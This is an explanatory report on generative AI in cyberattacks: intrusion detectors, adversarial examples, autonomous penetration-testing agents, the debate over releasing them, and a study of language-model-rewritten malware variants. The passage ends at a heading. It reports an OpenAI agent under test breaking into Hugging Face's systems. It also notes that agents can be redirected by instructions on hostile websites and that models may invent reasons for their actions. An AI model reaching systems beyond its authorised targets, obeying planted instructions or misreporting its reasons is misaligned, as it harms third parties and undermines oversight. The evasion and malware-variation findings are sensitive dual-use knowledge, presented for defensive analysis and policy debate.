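# Generative AI that creates cyberattack scenarios and adversarial examples: detection, unintended damage and ethics

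## How attacks are generated and how threats are detected

Generative models are machine-learning systems that produce new data, such as text, program code or network records, from patterns learned in training. In cybersecurity they can plan a break-in, find flaws in software, rewrite malicious code and alter files so that security software mislabels them. Security teams use this output in penetration tests, which are authorised attempts to break into a system to find its weaknesses. They also use it to train detectors, the software that labels files, network traffic or behaviour as malicious or harmless. Criminals and hostile states can use the same output in real attacks. Security researchers call a technology with both protective and harmful uses "dual use".

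### Three kinds of detector

*Intrusion Detection and Prevention Systems* (2007), a bulletin from the US standards agency NIST, defines intrusion detection as monitoring events in a computer system or network and analysing them for signs of possible incidents. Some detectors monitor network traffic, often from a point near a firewall, while others monitor a single machine's logs, active programs and file changes. NIST advised most organisations to use both types because each detects events that the other cannot.

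A detector needs a rule for telling malicious from harmless, and the oldest such rule is the signature, a fixed pattern that identifies known malicious code or traffic. The software compares incoming data with a list of signatures and raises an alert on a match. Martin Roesch developed Snort, one of the best-known tools of this kind, in 1998, and it still runs inside Cisco's commercial firewalls, according to *Network Intrusion Detection* (2025), a survey of the field by Feng and Sakurai. Signatures give few false alarms on known threats. Each alert also identifies its cause, an advantage noted in CyBOK's *Security Operations KA webinar slides*, teaching material from the Cyber Security Body of Knowledge. Keeping the list current takes expertise and time. Somebody has to analyse an attack before anyone can write a signature for it, so the method misses new attacks, and it can miss an old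 one whose code has changed. It also handles long intrusions badly, because a break-in may consist of several stages that each look ordinary, and a tool that matches isolated patterns does not connect them.

Anomaly detection flags departures from a description of normal behaviour. Administrators can write the description from their own policies, or software can learn it by observation. The method doesn't require knowledge of any particular flaw. According to *Analyse*, a Tampere University course page, it can therefore in theory detect attacks on zero-day vulnerabilities, which are flaws unknown to those who could fix them, provided that the attack shows up as an anomaly in the records. However, an intruder who logs in with a stolen password during office hours and opens the files the account's owner opens every day may leave no anomaly, while a software update or an unusual night shift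 can set off many alerts.

Trained classifiers learn from examples that people have labelled malicious or harmless. In most designs, software first converts each file or event into a list of numbers, such as its size or the length of a connection. Researchers call this numerical description the feature space, and the real files, programs and traffic behind it the problem space. Training adjusts the classifier until its output matches the labels as often as possible. A good classifier can recognise a new variant of a known attack, whereas a signature needs an exact match. It performs poorly on inputs unlike anything in its training data and on inputs deliberately altered to mislead it. Feng and Sakurai trace neural-network detectors back to 2001 and find that, more than two decades later, they still face significant difficulties in deployment.

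Part of the difficulty is that malicious events are rare. Suppose a network records a million events a day, of which 100 belong to an attack, and a detector catches 99% of the malicious events while wrongly flagging 1% of the harmless ones. It will raise 99 correct alerts and 9,999 false ones. Only about one alert in a hundred is real, and a small security team will soon stop reading them. A buyer can learn little about how many alerts will be false from an accuracy figure measured on a test set that is half malicious.

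The methods also overlap in practice. A neural network that learns normal behaviour can act as an anomaly detector, and many products since the mid-2010s have combined rules with machine learning, though signatures have remained the foundation.

### Four kinds of generated output

The phrase "AI-generated attack" covers at least four different things, and treating them as one causes much confusion. A fictional hospital, Eastmere General, illustrates the differences. It has an appointment system, a database of patient records, a program that displays scans, and detectors of all three kinds.

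An *attack scenario* is a described or executable sequence of steps by which an intruder could reach a goal in a given system. For Eastmere, a model might write two pages on how someone who had taken over a supplier's account could get from the appointment system to the patient records. The hospital may already know about every weakness in the scenario. The security team can read it and cut back the supplier's access. A detector can't detect the attack until someone starts carrying out the steps.

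A *newly found vulnerability* is a software flaw that existed before the model found it. Suppose a model examines Eastmere's scan viewer and finds an error that the manufacturer does not know about. Every other hospital with the same viewer has the same error, and better detectors at Eastmere will not remove it. The manufacturer has to write a fix. This is the reason for coordinated disclosure, in which the finder tells the maintainer privately and publishes after there has been time to write the fix. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, an evaluator's report on an OpenAI model, describes multiple zero-day vulnerabilities that the model found and exploited in widely used software and mobile systems. Irregular was reporting them to the parties concerned and withheld the technical details because some of the flaws might still be present in deployed systems.

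A *rewritten variant* is an existing malicious program in a changed form. Eastmere's antivirus software holds a signature for one piece of ransomware, a program that locks files and demands payment. If a language model rewrites the program to do the same job with different code, the signature may no longer match. But the variant still locks thousands of files in a short time, which an anomaly detector on the file server may well flag.

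An *adversarial example* is an input altered so that a machine-learning model misclassifies it. At Eastmere, the target would be the trained classifier that screens email attachments, and the alteration's only purpose would be to change how the classifier labels an attachment. An attachment that Eastmere's classifier mislabels may be labelled correctly by the one in the next town, so whether it counts as an adversarial example depends on the model. Researchers can also construct adversarial examples in feature space, as lists of numbers, without creating a file. Such a list harms nobody unless there is a working program whose features match those numbers, which is much harder to make.

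A file can be both a variant and an adversarial example if the rewriting also misleads a classifier. However, evidence about one kind of attack does not necessarily apply to another. A model's skill at writing scenarios is not evidence that its variants evade detectors, and a detector that fails on altered numerical inputs in a laboratory may still catch the real program from its behaviour.

### How models produce them

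Ian Goodfellow and colleagues at the Université de Montréal introduced the generative adversarial network (GAN) in 2014. It consists of two neural networks, a generator that turns random numbers into candidate data and a discriminator that estimates the probability that a sample is real. Training makes the discriminator better at telling real data from generated data, and adjusts the generator so that the discriminator errs more often. If real data have density p(x) and generated data have density q(x), the best possible discriminator, given equal numbers of each, outputs p(x) / (p(x) + q(x)). Once the generator exactly matches the distribution of the real data, this equals one half for every sample and the discriminator can only guess.

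Training often stops short of that point. The generator may produce only a few kinds of convincing output, a failure called mode collapse, which is a problem for a security team that wants varied attack traffic. Security researchers have used GANs to produce artificial network records. In other work, such as MalGAN, the discriminator separates malicious data from harmless data instead of real from artificial, so training pushes the generator toward data that a detector mislabels. Such a GAN usually produces a set of numbers in feature space and cannot plan a break-in.

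Language models learn from large collections of text and code to predict the next word or word fragment, and they write by repeating that prediction. Because their training data include programs, manuals and security reports, they can draft an attack scenario, restructure a program or point to suspicious source code. They usually sample from several likely continuations, so the same request can produce many versions. Without tools, a language model only outputs text, so someone else has to check whether the flaw it points to exists or the program it rewrote runs.

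An agent closes this gap. It is a language model connected to tools, and it chooses and carries out a series of actions toward a goal. *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* (Happe, Cito and Wachter, 2026) divides such a system into the model and a scaffold, the surrounding program that links the model to its environment. The model proposes an action, the scaffold executes it, and the model uses the result to propose the next one. The agent can therefore adjust after a failed attempt and check whether a suspected flaw is real. The scaffold typically behaves the same way on every run, but the model does not. Users can often swap the model after the tool's release, so the tool can gain abilities its makers never tested, even if the scaffold stays the same. Happe and colleagues therefore want tool authors to name the exact models they used and to test at least two, so that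 readers can tell how much of a result comes from the scaffold.

People apply the word "autonomous" to quite different arrangements. With an ordinary chat assistant, a person asks, reads the answer and decides what to do with it. An agent with a human in the loop carries out actions but waits for approval at certain points. A fully autonomous agent chooses every step towards its goal, though a person still sets the goal, supplies the tools and switches it on. Happe and colleagues add that keeping a human in the loop can give less control than it seems to, because a user who hands over one task may set off many hidden steps. They also regard human approval as protection only against accidents, since a malicious operator will approve the attack.

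### From fixed tools to agents

Before language models, penetration testers used tools that behaved largely predictably. Nessus scans systems for known vulnerabilities, and Metasploit delivers ready-made attacks from a curated collection. A skilled person chose the target and the tool, and repeated runs gave much the same output. Happe and colleagues describe three stages in the move away from this approach.

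The first phase, in 2023, followed the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. Security specialists mostly used language models to gather public information about a target or to get advice during a test. A few researchers already tried letting the model act alone. GPT-3.5 had limited ability at this and GPT-4 showed more promise, but connecting either to real tools was tedious.

In 2024 and 2025 that obstacle went away. Model providers added tool calling, a standard way for a model to request that a program be run, and researchers released many penetration-testing agents. Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, arrived in early 2025 and improved the agents further. Happe and colleagues judge that prototypes such as cochise and Incalmo could now match junior penetration testers. Happe and Cito built cochise, so this is partly an assessment of their own work.

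The paper's third stage is 2026, under a heading that poses the question of whether off-the-shelf models are beating human testers. A new generation of models had begun to appear around November 2025, and with them cochise's reported success rate rose by a factor of 16 to 25. An increase that large implies that the earlier rate was very low. Amazon began selling an autonomous penetration-testing service in March 2026. In April, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which completed a simulated 32-step attack on a company network without special training for cybersecurity. Anthropic restricted access to the model through Project Glasswing. OpenAI released GPT-5.5, a model of comparable ability, the same month.

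### Where agents stand in December 2026

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models on practice networks called cyber ranges. Mythos Preview completed one of its simulated attacks, "The Last Ones", on a network that represents a small, weakly defended company and contains a route planted for models to find. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, reports that two OpenAI models broke into a much harder range without human help. That range has stronger security controls and no planted route.

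GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished, while GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had released only in July, failed every time. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports medians of 15.4 hours and $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra, and 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. These are a better guide than the quickest run, which headlines favoured and which took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50. The models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built or repaired their own tools, which AISI had not seen on its ranges before. AISI had spent five months building this range and had expected it to last much longer.

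The results support OpenAI's decision to place both models at "Critical", the top level of its scale for cyber risk. When GPT-6 Astra received that rating, Fortune (2026) explained it as the ability to find and exploit unknown flaws without human oversight under the right conditions. In an OpenAI test built around 20 serious vulnerabilities, the model had found and exploited two others that nobody had reported. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, which reviewed the design of AISI's range, published a blog post titled *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026).

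Several conditions of the test favoured the models. AISI had switched off the safeguards that limit help with hacking in public use. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) notes that a configuration mistake gave the models more initial access to internal systems than AISI intended, so they began roughly where an intruder with a foothold would, but without login credentials. The range is smaller than most company networks and has no cloud systems or real users, which leaves less to navigate but also fewer ways in. AISI regards the results as a minimum for what the models can do, and it has yet to run other laboratories' models on the range. Zero Energy had automated security controls but no security team monitoring it or responding, so the 23 successful runs do not show whether an agent could stay undetected on a live network.

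## Three views on building systems that generate attacks

The agents that broke into AISI's hardest practice network could do the same work for a hospital's own testers or for a criminal gang. People in the field draw three conclusions from this. Some want defenders to generate attacks themselves and share the means to do so as widely as they can. Others would restrict release while attackers stand to gain more than defenders. A third group thinks the danger is overstated or lies elsewhere, because real intruders get in by familiar methods and rarely need anything more sophisticated.

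### The case for sharing

One view is that defenders should build attack generators and give everybody access to them, because untested defences tend to fail when they are first attacked. Finding weak points takes skilled testers, who are scarce and too expensive for many organisations. Generative models could produce test attacks cheaply. Criminals will get such models whether or not anyone publishes them, so withholding them mainly keeps them from people who follow the rules.

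The argument is older than language models. Happe and colleagues recount that security practitioners who favoured "full disclosure" published flaws and attack tools openly to force somebody to act, while software vendors and emergency response teams preferred coordinated disclosure. Supporters of full disclosure knew that criminals would read what they published, but held that defenders could not protect themselves against something they had never heard of. Universities had a similar dispute over whether to teach students to break into systems. The two studies of it that Happe and colleagues cite both concluded that competent defenders need the training. Both also proposed codes of conduct, supervision and certification, which would give some control over who received the knowledge.

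Builders of attack agents most often justify their work by citing the scarcity of security expertise. Happe and Cito (2026), in *Recognition Without Mitigation*, examined 54 papers that present autonomous agents for penetration testing. In 39, the stated benefit was easing the shortage of testers or widening access to security, and in eight it was preparing defenders. The professional body ISC2 puts the worldwide shortage of cybersecurity workers at 4.7 million. A hospital like the fictional Eastmere General might pay for a penetration test once a year but change its systems every week. An agent could repeat the test after each change.

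Saxe, in *Banning Mythos represents a basic misunderstanding of AI cybersecurity*, bases the premise about untested defences on a long career in the industry. Whenever one of Saxe's employers ran an internal test or hired outsiders, the testers reached their objectives "to an alarming degree". If testers nearly always get in, skilled intruders can too, so a better attack tool helps the hospital find its weaknesses more than it helps those intruders attack. This argument doesn't cover people who could not have attacked the hospital without the tool.

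Hugging Face, a company that hosts openly available models, made a more technical argument in April 2026. Its *AI and the Future of Cybersecurity* (2026) attributes the success of Anthropic's Mythos at finding flaws to a system that combined the model with computing power, suitable training data and a purpose-built scaffold. Other groups can assemble comparable systems, perhaps with smaller and cheaper models. Security then becomes a race to detect flaws, verify them, coordinate the response and distribute patches. Many people can work on each of these stages in an open project, while a single company has to do all of them for a closed product. Keeping source code secret also protects less than it did, because models increasingly help people work out what a compiled program does. The company recommends limiting agents' autonomy through a fixed set of permitted actions, human approval at certain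 steps and open logs, arguing that people can't properly supervise an agent without seeing what it did.

In July, an autonomous agent, which turned out to be running OpenAI models under test, broke into Hugging Face's systems. The security team first took the evidence to a commercial American model, but its safeguards blocked the analysis, so the team used GLM 5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, on its own machines. Clem Delangue, the chief executive, told Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model*, that attackers ignore guardrails, that defenders need the same capabilities, and that open release is the quickest way to get them to more than the biggest companies. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* reports that, after OpenAI acknowledged its part, Delangue called for "broad access to AI for every defender, everywhere". In September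 he addressed the UN Security Council. Goodtech's *« Le danger, c'est l'asymétrie »* (2026), a French article sympathetic to open source, summarises him as saying that the main danger was a handful of private companies having the most capable models to themselves. ORF America's *Why OpenAI's Hugging Face Hack is Part of a Wider Problem* likewise concludes that open models should be the foundation of cyber defence rather than a fallback.

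Delangue's business depends on open models, which is a reason to check the argument but not to dismiss it. Scarce testers and untested defences are good reasons to build attack generators and let hospitals use them, but not to release them to everyone. The case for open release also depends on attackers soon having equivalent tools anyway. If a gang would otherwise have waited a year for such a tool, open release lets it have one a year earlier.

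During the July incident, Hugging Face needed a capable model in an emergency, and prior approval from a commercial provider might have met that need. Delangue would reply that defenders should not have to ask permission. A company under attack may also have good reasons not to send its internal records to another firm. Both arguments favor tools that defenders can run themselves.

### The case for restriction

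Happe and colleagues build attack agents, so we would not expect them to favour restriction. Their argument starts from the idea that a security tool can be open-ended, or "indeterminate" in their terms, in its behaviour, its impact or its users.

An agent's model draws each action from a range of possibilities, so a reviewer cannot list in advance everything the agent will do. Asking the model afterwards why it acted may not help, since it can invent a plausible reason. The user may also have swapped in a stronger model. Few builders seem to consider this. Of the 54 papers Happe and Cito examined, only two acknowledged that better models would make the published agent easier to abuse.

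The agent's impact is indeterminate because it has no particular target. A conventional exploit attacks one flaw in one product, and its author can warn the manufacturer and wait for a patch before publishing. An agent receives a general goal and a large set of tools, and Happe and colleagues compare building one to teaching students penetration testing. Coordinated disclosure of the tool itself is practically impossible because there is no manufacturer to warn. The agent also reads text from the systems it visits, so instructions on a hostile website may turn it against somebody else.

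No one can say who will use these systems or how many users there will be. Penetration testers used to need long training, during which they also learned the ethics of the profession. Someone who pays for a model by the request can skip both the training and the ethics, and may not know enough to judge what the agent is doing. Happe and colleagues call this a capability-ethics gap.

Happe and colleagues base their argument on the combination of these three properties and do not present any one of them as new. When a tool is open-ended in one respect, limits on the other two can compensate. Agents are open-ended in all three respects, so they lack those compensating limits. The researchers know of no earlier class of attack tool for which this was true.

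Happe and colleagues offer three older tools for comparison. A fuzzer feeds a program large numbers of unusual inputs and records which ones make it fail. Nobody knows beforehand what it will find, but they say that its users are limited because it needs infrastructure of a kind that defenders have, and that its impact is limited because its output is an inert list of findings. The limit on users is weaker than they suggest, since free fuzzers run on ordinary computers. The limit on impact matters more, because a skilled person still has to turn a crash into an attack, whereas an agent can do that step too.

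Scanning a power plant with the vulnerability scanner Nessus can have unpredictable effects because the scan may upset fragile control equipment. However, few people have physical access to the plant, and the rules agreed for a penetration test fix what the tester may scan. Because these limits come from the plant and the contract, a plant could also impose them on an agent. They don't stop an intruder who has found another way in, whether that intruder uses Nessus or an agent. The case therefore shows how a careful organisation could use an agent safely more than it shows why agents are different.

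Metasploit is the hardest case for the argument. It gave ready-made attacks to many more people, and Happe and colleagues count two remaining limits: its collection of attacks is curated, and the operator chooses the target. But the second limit protects nobody when the operator is a criminal. Metasploit therefore did little to restrict who could launch attacks or whom criminals could target, and the security field tolerated it. The collection still limited misuse because its attacks mostly exploit flaws that manufacturers know about and can fix. An agent isn't confined to a collection, and GPT-6 Astra has exploited flaws that nobody had reported.

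The argument still holds in these cases, but in a narrower form. A careful user can still put limits around an agent to prevent accidents, but agents remove the last limit that the older tools had against malicious use. In the comparison with students, a trained person is also unpredictable, can attack many kinds of system and may turn to crime, yet universities go on training people. Unlike a copied model, though, a graduate takes years to train, can attack only so many targets at once and can go to prison.

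Even so, the loss of the old limits does not show that attackers will do more harm than defenders prevent, and Happe and colleagues argue for that claim separately. An attacker can start cheaply and repeat an attack for almost nothing, while defenders, already short of staff, have to check reports, patch systems and expel intruders. They expect attackers to gain in the short term but think that wider access to testing may help defenders in the long term. The restrictions they propose would last until defenders are better prepared or reliable technical controls exist. They generally favour open-weight models, for transparency and to help defenders, but make an exception for models with offensive abilities. They advise the makers of those models to check users' identities and offer structured access, which lets approved users reach a model through a controlled service without receiving its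 weights.

Structured access restores a limit on users, but that may not be enough. The tools in the comparison cases were limited in two of three respects, while an agent behind an identity check is limited in only one. The models that broke into Hugging Face were being tested at OpenAI, so no unvetted user was involved. The reasoning therefore supports identity checks only in combination with limits on what an agent may do, and Happe and colleagues recommend human oversight whenever an agent works outside a contained test environment.

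Anthropic reached a similar position with a shorter argument. *Project Glasswing* (2026) explains that the company was withholding Claude Mythos Preview from general release because the model could outperform all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting flaws. Anthropic expected comparable models to spread soon, possibly to people with no commitment to using them safely, and warned that the damage could be severe. Because the same abilities were also valuable for fixing flaws, it let selected organisations that build or maintain critical software use the model first. It said that general use of such models would have to wait for safeguards that could detect and block their most dangerous output. Anthropic has since widened access for verified security professionals.

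In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*, the independent developer Willison (2026) acknowledged that calling a product too dangerous to sell also advertises it, but he still accepted Anthropic's decision to restrict access. Maintainers of Linux and of the widely used program curl had begun to report receiving many good AI-written vulnerability reports, and Willison thought giving trusted teams extra time was a reasonable trade-off. According to Brockman, in *The Defender’s Window*, OpenAI also began releasing its cyber capabilities only to trusted defenders, to give them an advantage over attackers.

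Anthropic and Delangue both expect attackers to obtain these capabilities, but they disagree about how useful the time before then is. Anthropic argues that a head start lets the owners of important software make repairs that will protect everyone who runs it, while Delangue objects that a few large organisations get the head start and most defenders do not. The length of the head start matters to both arguments. Axios' *New AI tools speed up known hacking tactics, early testers say* (2026) noted that in April Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, expected open-source and Chinese developers to match Mythos's cyber abilities within six to twelve months. Brockman writes that several companies have released open-weight models with cyber capabilities since OpenAI's policy began. Such a short head start is useful only if the repairs are finished and installed before it ends.

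### The case that the danger is overstated

Sceptics make two arguments, one about adversarial examples and one about agents, and either could be right without the other.

Much research on adversarial examples assumes an attacker who knows the target model's gradients. The gradient measures how much the model's output would change if each number in the input changed slightly, so an attacker can use it to find the alterations that would mislead the model most. In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022) argue that actual attackers use simple tactics instead, and that practitioners have therefore given defences against adversarial examples a low priority. When they presented the paper in February 2023, Apruzzese and colleagues based the argument on the resources an attack requires. Any attack will succeed given enough resources, so a defence only has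 to make the attack require a lot of them, and an attacker will choose the route that requires the fewest. The attacker's goal is to steal data or money, and misleading a classifier is at most a step towards it. The classifier is usually one of several layers of defence, some of which involve no machine learning, and the attacker has to get past all of them.

Network detectors make the attacker's task harder still. An intruder normally has no access to the model inside the detector. elShehaby and Matrawy (2026), in *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems*, point out that outsiders do not see its verdicts either, so they cannot learn by trial and error. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) notes that the numbers describing network traffic depend on one another, which also restricts the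 changes an attacker could make in practice. The argument about access does not apply to every detector, since criminals can often obtain the same antivirus product as their victims.

Apruzzese and colleagues searched a public database of AI incidents and found none that stemmed from adversarial examples. At the end of the talk, they answered the question of whether real attackers compute gradients with "We cannot prove it (yet)". An attack that a detector mislabels may leave no incident to report, so such a database is poor evidence about successful attacks. *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, a survey of 271 industrial practitioners, partly supports the sceptics. It found that researchers often assume attackers have information they would rarely have in practice, but also that all six attack types it examined apply to systems in use.

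The argument from cost, made in 2022, was that researchers counted queries and computing time but left out human labour, which is often a large part of an attack's cost. Cheap agents, which were hard to foresee then, weaken this argument because they reduce that labour. An attack that was too laborious for a criminal in 2022 may now be practical, and the claim about what real attackers do would then need checking again.

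The argument about agents comes mostly from security professionals who tried the new models in the spring of 2026. Early users told Axios in April that the models' main advances were in speed, scale and turning flaws into working attacks, not in hacking in entirely new ways. A month later, Insurance Journal's *Fears of Unfettered Hacking Spurred by Anthropic’s Mythos AI Model Overstated* (2026) quoted Isaac Evans, head of the software security firm Semgrep, who called Mythos a real technical advance but thought the official response went beyond what anyone knew about its real-world effects. Cynthia Kaiser, a former FBI cybersecurity official, said that attackers had become very good without AI, that ransomware attacks could take less than an hour, and that most threats still didn't rely on AI.

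On this view, people overstate the danger and also look for it in the wrong place. A researcher with early access to Mythos said that for months, if not years, AI had already been finding more bugs than people could handle. The hard part was confirming them, deciding which mattered and fixing them without breaking anything. A government that worries mainly about discovery will then focus on controlling models, when hospitals and software maintainers need help with repairs. Axios' *Tapping the powers of Mythos-like models still requires human intervention* (2026) also suggested that results might depend less on autonomous hacking than on how well people direct the systems and check their output.

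The premise that expert direction is needed has held up worst. GPT-6.2 Astra has since broken into AISI's hardest range without human help. The claim about familiar methods has held up better, but it is only partly reassuring, because a known attack that takes minutes may succeed before anyone has the time to notice it that a week-long attack would have given them. Andrew Rubin, the head of the security firm Illumio, told Axios that defenders who work at human speed lose to attackers who work at machine speed.

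### Which views can be held together

None of these writers wants defenders to stop generating attacks. They disagree about who else should have access to systems that generate them, and about how much that access matters. The same system cannot be given to everyone now and also kept from most people for a year, but most other combinations of these views are possible, and people hold them.

Happe and colleagues support restriction while accepting one of the sceptics' main premises. From the abuse reports of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, they conclude that malicious users have mostly sped up their existing work and seldom attempted anything new. This still concerns them, because attacks that are easy to repeat can overwhelm defenders without being new. Scepticism about the danger is just as compatible with support for sharing. Interconnects' *Claude Mythos and misguided open-weight fearmongering*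 defends open-weight models partly by arguing that few people can afford the hardware to run the leading ones. It also concedes that, above some threshold of capability, the risk of cyber abuse might make open release "morally grey". Anyone who accepts this supports sharing below the threshold and restriction above it, and has to say where the threshold lies.

The answer can also differ by type of output. Adversarial examples that exist only as lists of numbers could circulate freely, while access to agents could require an identity check. But if intruders never use adversarial examples, training a detector to resist them doesn't prevent attacks, just as publishing them doesn't help criminals.

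The three positions lead to different expectations on five points. Not all their supporters have addressed every point, and the sceptics' entries on containment and access in particular are inferences from their premises.

| | Share widely | Restrict for now | Danger overstated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | Detectors that nobody has tested against generated attacks will miss many of them, and testing will reveal the gaps. | Agents that vary their actions will get past detectors faster than defenders can adapt. | Simple, long-known tricks will cause most misses. Adversarial examples will rarely appear in real intrusions. |
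| Benefit to defence | Large, especially for organisations that cannot afford testers. | Real, but slow to arrive, because defenders lack the staff to act on what agents find. | Limited by how fast people can check and repair flaws. |
| Containment | Fixed permissions, human approval and open logs will keep most agents on authorised targets. | Agents will sometimes reach other systems, even with well-meaning operators. | Accidents will resemble those that existing tools cause. |
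| Who gains first | Defenders if access is open, attackers if it is closed. | Attackers, if release comes before defenders are ready. | Neither side gains decisively. Existing attackers work faster. |
| Access | Restrictions will hamper defenders and barely slow attackers. | A delay will leave time to repair important software. | Access rules will matter less than skill, money and the capacity to make repairs. |

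## Whether machine-written attack variants escape detection

Studies from 2026 disagree on whether malware variants rewritten by language models escape detection, partly because researchers tested different detectors and defined escape differently. The case for restriction would be stronger if most variants escaped, because attackers could renew their tools faster than defenders learned to recognise them. Evidence that existing products catch nearly all of them would support the sceptics.

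### Why generation makes detection harder

A signature is useful only when the same program turns up somewhere else. Suppose a gang attacks one hospital and then Eastmere General. If both receive the same file, a signature written after the first attack protects Eastmere. If a model rewrites the file in between, the signature helps only if it matches something that both versions share.

Malware that alters its own appearance is much older than language models. But Hortea, Varlese and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Infinite Mutation Engine?* that a person had to write the templates for these alterations, which limited how much the versions could vary. A language model needs no template, so its versions can differ in how they carry out the same task as well as in how they look.

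Variety also makes malicious files harder to sort. Security companies receive far more suspicious files than their staff can read, so they use software to group similar files into families, and an analyst studies a few from each. If one family arrives as several hundred seemingly unrelated files, analysts have more to read and may not notice that a single campaign produced them. Longer lists of signatures also take more computing time to check. Feng and Sakurai warn that matching many signatures against fast traffic can delay a detector or make it miss events, and that mistakes in hurried updates can create gaps in detection or cause false alerts.

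Trained classifiers tolerate small changes better, but their training data go out of date because the labelled examples come from past attacks and experts need time to label new ones. In the meantime, the classifier keeps sorting files, and its output does not show that the examples no longer resemble current attacks.

A high volume of alerts does harm even when the detectors work, because an analyst who has dismissed two hundred false ones in a morning will look less carefully at the next.

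### What a small rise in false alarms costs

A hypothetical network has a million events a day, 10 of them malicious. Its detector catches 90% of the malicious events and wrongly flags 0.1% of the harmless ones, so analysts receive 9 true alerts and about 1,000 false ones a day. If attackers switch to new variants and detection falls to 60%, the analysts see only 6 of the 10 malicious events. Many detectors score each event and raise an alert when the score passes a threshold. The team can lower that threshold until the detector catches 9 malicious events again, but it will then flag more harmless events too. If the false-alarm rate rises to 0.5%, the analysts receive about 5,000 false alerts a day along with the 9 true ones.

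If each alert takes five minutes to review, also an invented figure, the daily workload grows from 84 hours to 417. Covering it would take about 52 analysts on eight-hour shifts, up from about 10. Even so, a report on this detector could truthfully state that it catches the new variants as well as it caught the old ones.

If p is the malicious share of events, d the detection rate and f the false-alarm rate, the share of alerts that are real is pd / (pd + (1 − p)f). When attacks are rare, this is close to pd/f, so multiplying f by five cuts the share to about a fifth, here from 1 in 112 to 1 in 557. Improving d could not make up for this, because it was already 90%.

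Real detectors can have much higher false-alarm rates than the invented one. *LLM-Driven Feature-Level Adversarial Attacks on Android Malware Detectors* (2025) reports that three trained classifiers of Android apps, before any attack, caught about 97% of malicious apps and wrongly flagged between 2.07% and 3.40% of harmless ones. At the lowest of those rates, a million harmless items would produce about 20,700 false alerts. Three general-purpose language models used in place of the classifiers wrongly flagged between 14% and 20% of harmless apps, although the rate fell to between 1.8% and 4.4% once the researchers gave the models relevant reference material.

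The invented example overstates the danger if all 10 events belong to a single intrusion, because catching any one of them may be enough to uncover it. With 60% detection, the chance of missing all 10 would be 0.4^10, or about one in 10,000, if the misses were independent. In practice, a variant that gets past a detector once will probably get past it again, so the true chance is higher.

### Two hundred versions of one program

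Much of the research on rewritten malware counts how often it evades a detector, but Hortea and colleagues measured how much the versions differ from one another. In their May 2026 study, Claude Opus 4.6, a commercial model from Anthropic, wrote a program that finds files, encrypts them and sends them to a server, as data thieves and ransomware gangs do. The program had one part for each task and a fourth that connected them. For 100 versions, the researchers told the model only what the program should do, and for another 100 they also asked for code unlike the earlier versions. They ran every version in an isolated environment, with dummy files and a simulated server, and kept only those that worked.

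To compare two versions of a program, the researchers represented each as a tree that shows how its statements nest. The structural distance is the number of edits that turn one tree into the other, divided by the size of the larger tree, so it runs from 0 for identical structure to 1. For the semantic distance, a second model, trained on code, converted each program into a list of numbers meant to represent what the code does, and the researchers measured how far apart the lists were. The average distances were as follows.

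| Part of the program | Structural distance, no request for variety | Structural distance, variety requested | Semantic distance, no request for variety | Semantic distance, variety requested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finding files | 0.35 | 0.38 | 0.065 | 0.076 |
| Encrypting | 0.38 | 0.43 | 0.12 | 0.11 |
| Sending | 0.24 | 0.26 | 0.17 | 0.10 |
| Connecting the parts | 0.085 | 0.38 | 0.025 | 0.14 |

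The model varied its code a good deal without being asked, except for the connecting part, which came out nearly the same each time unless the model was asked for variety. Asking for variety also changed the encryption more than the averages suggest: 89 of the 100 versions used the same general type of design without the request, but no two did with it.

This variety largely prevented the researchers from sorting the versions into families by structure. Their clustering program set aside any item without close neighbours. When they had asked for variety, it set aside 88% to 93% of the versions for three of the four parts. Versions of the sending part fell into two clear groups.

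The semantic comparison gave almost the opposite result. For three of the four parts, all 100 deliberately varied versions fell into a single group. Hortea and colleagues regard this as a weakness because the code-reading model could not tell quite different designs apart. But the same result might help defenders recognise a malware family, provided that harmless programs fall into other groups. The study compared malicious versions only with each other, so its results can't show which interpretation is right.

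The researchers then looked for signatures and found that, in both sets of 100, a single short pattern appeared in every complete program. When they examined each part separately, at most three patterns covered all its versions. The model had rewritten the inside of each part but left the connections between parts unchanged, producing variety that Hortea and colleagues call "wide but shallow".

The set-up partly explains the perfect score. The researchers had specified how the parts must fit together, which guaranteed that the versions would share some text, and they do not expect the result to hold for every way of building such a program. They also had all the versions when they searched for the pattern, whereas an antivirus company usually starts with one captured file and has to guess which piece of it will recur. To avoid false alarms, the researchers excluded patterns made up entirely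 of the programming language's standard vocabulary, which is a weaker check than testing the pattern on a large collection of harmless software.

Each working version cost $0.41 without a request for variety and $0.73 with one. Without the provider's discount for text repeated across requests, those prices would have been $0.44 and $1.16. One version costs about as much as a minute of a skilled analyst's time. An attacker could send a different version to each of a thousand victims for well under $1,500, not counting the work of setting up the system or breaking into anything, which the study left out.

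Hortea and colleagues also tried seven small models that run on an ordinary computer, and asked them only for the file-finding part. Across 19,771 attempts, the five smallest never produced a working version. The largest, with 1.5 billion parameters, succeeded 126 times in 2,480 attempts, or about 5%. Its versions looked more varied than Claude's on both measures, but they found that much of the difference came from broken code and stray text. The researchers conclude that attackers still need a leading commercial model, but the test does not establish this because it did not include larger open-weight models such as GLM 5.2, which Hugging Face ran on its own machines in July.

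The study also used only one commercial model and one programming language, Lua. Attackers deploy Lua programs as plain text, so a scanner reads the code as the model wrote it. In compiled languages, the compiler might hide the differences between variants or add to them. Hortea and colleagues did not test an antivirus product, and they deliberately excluded detectors that monitor what a program does when it runs.

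### Why other studies find large drops

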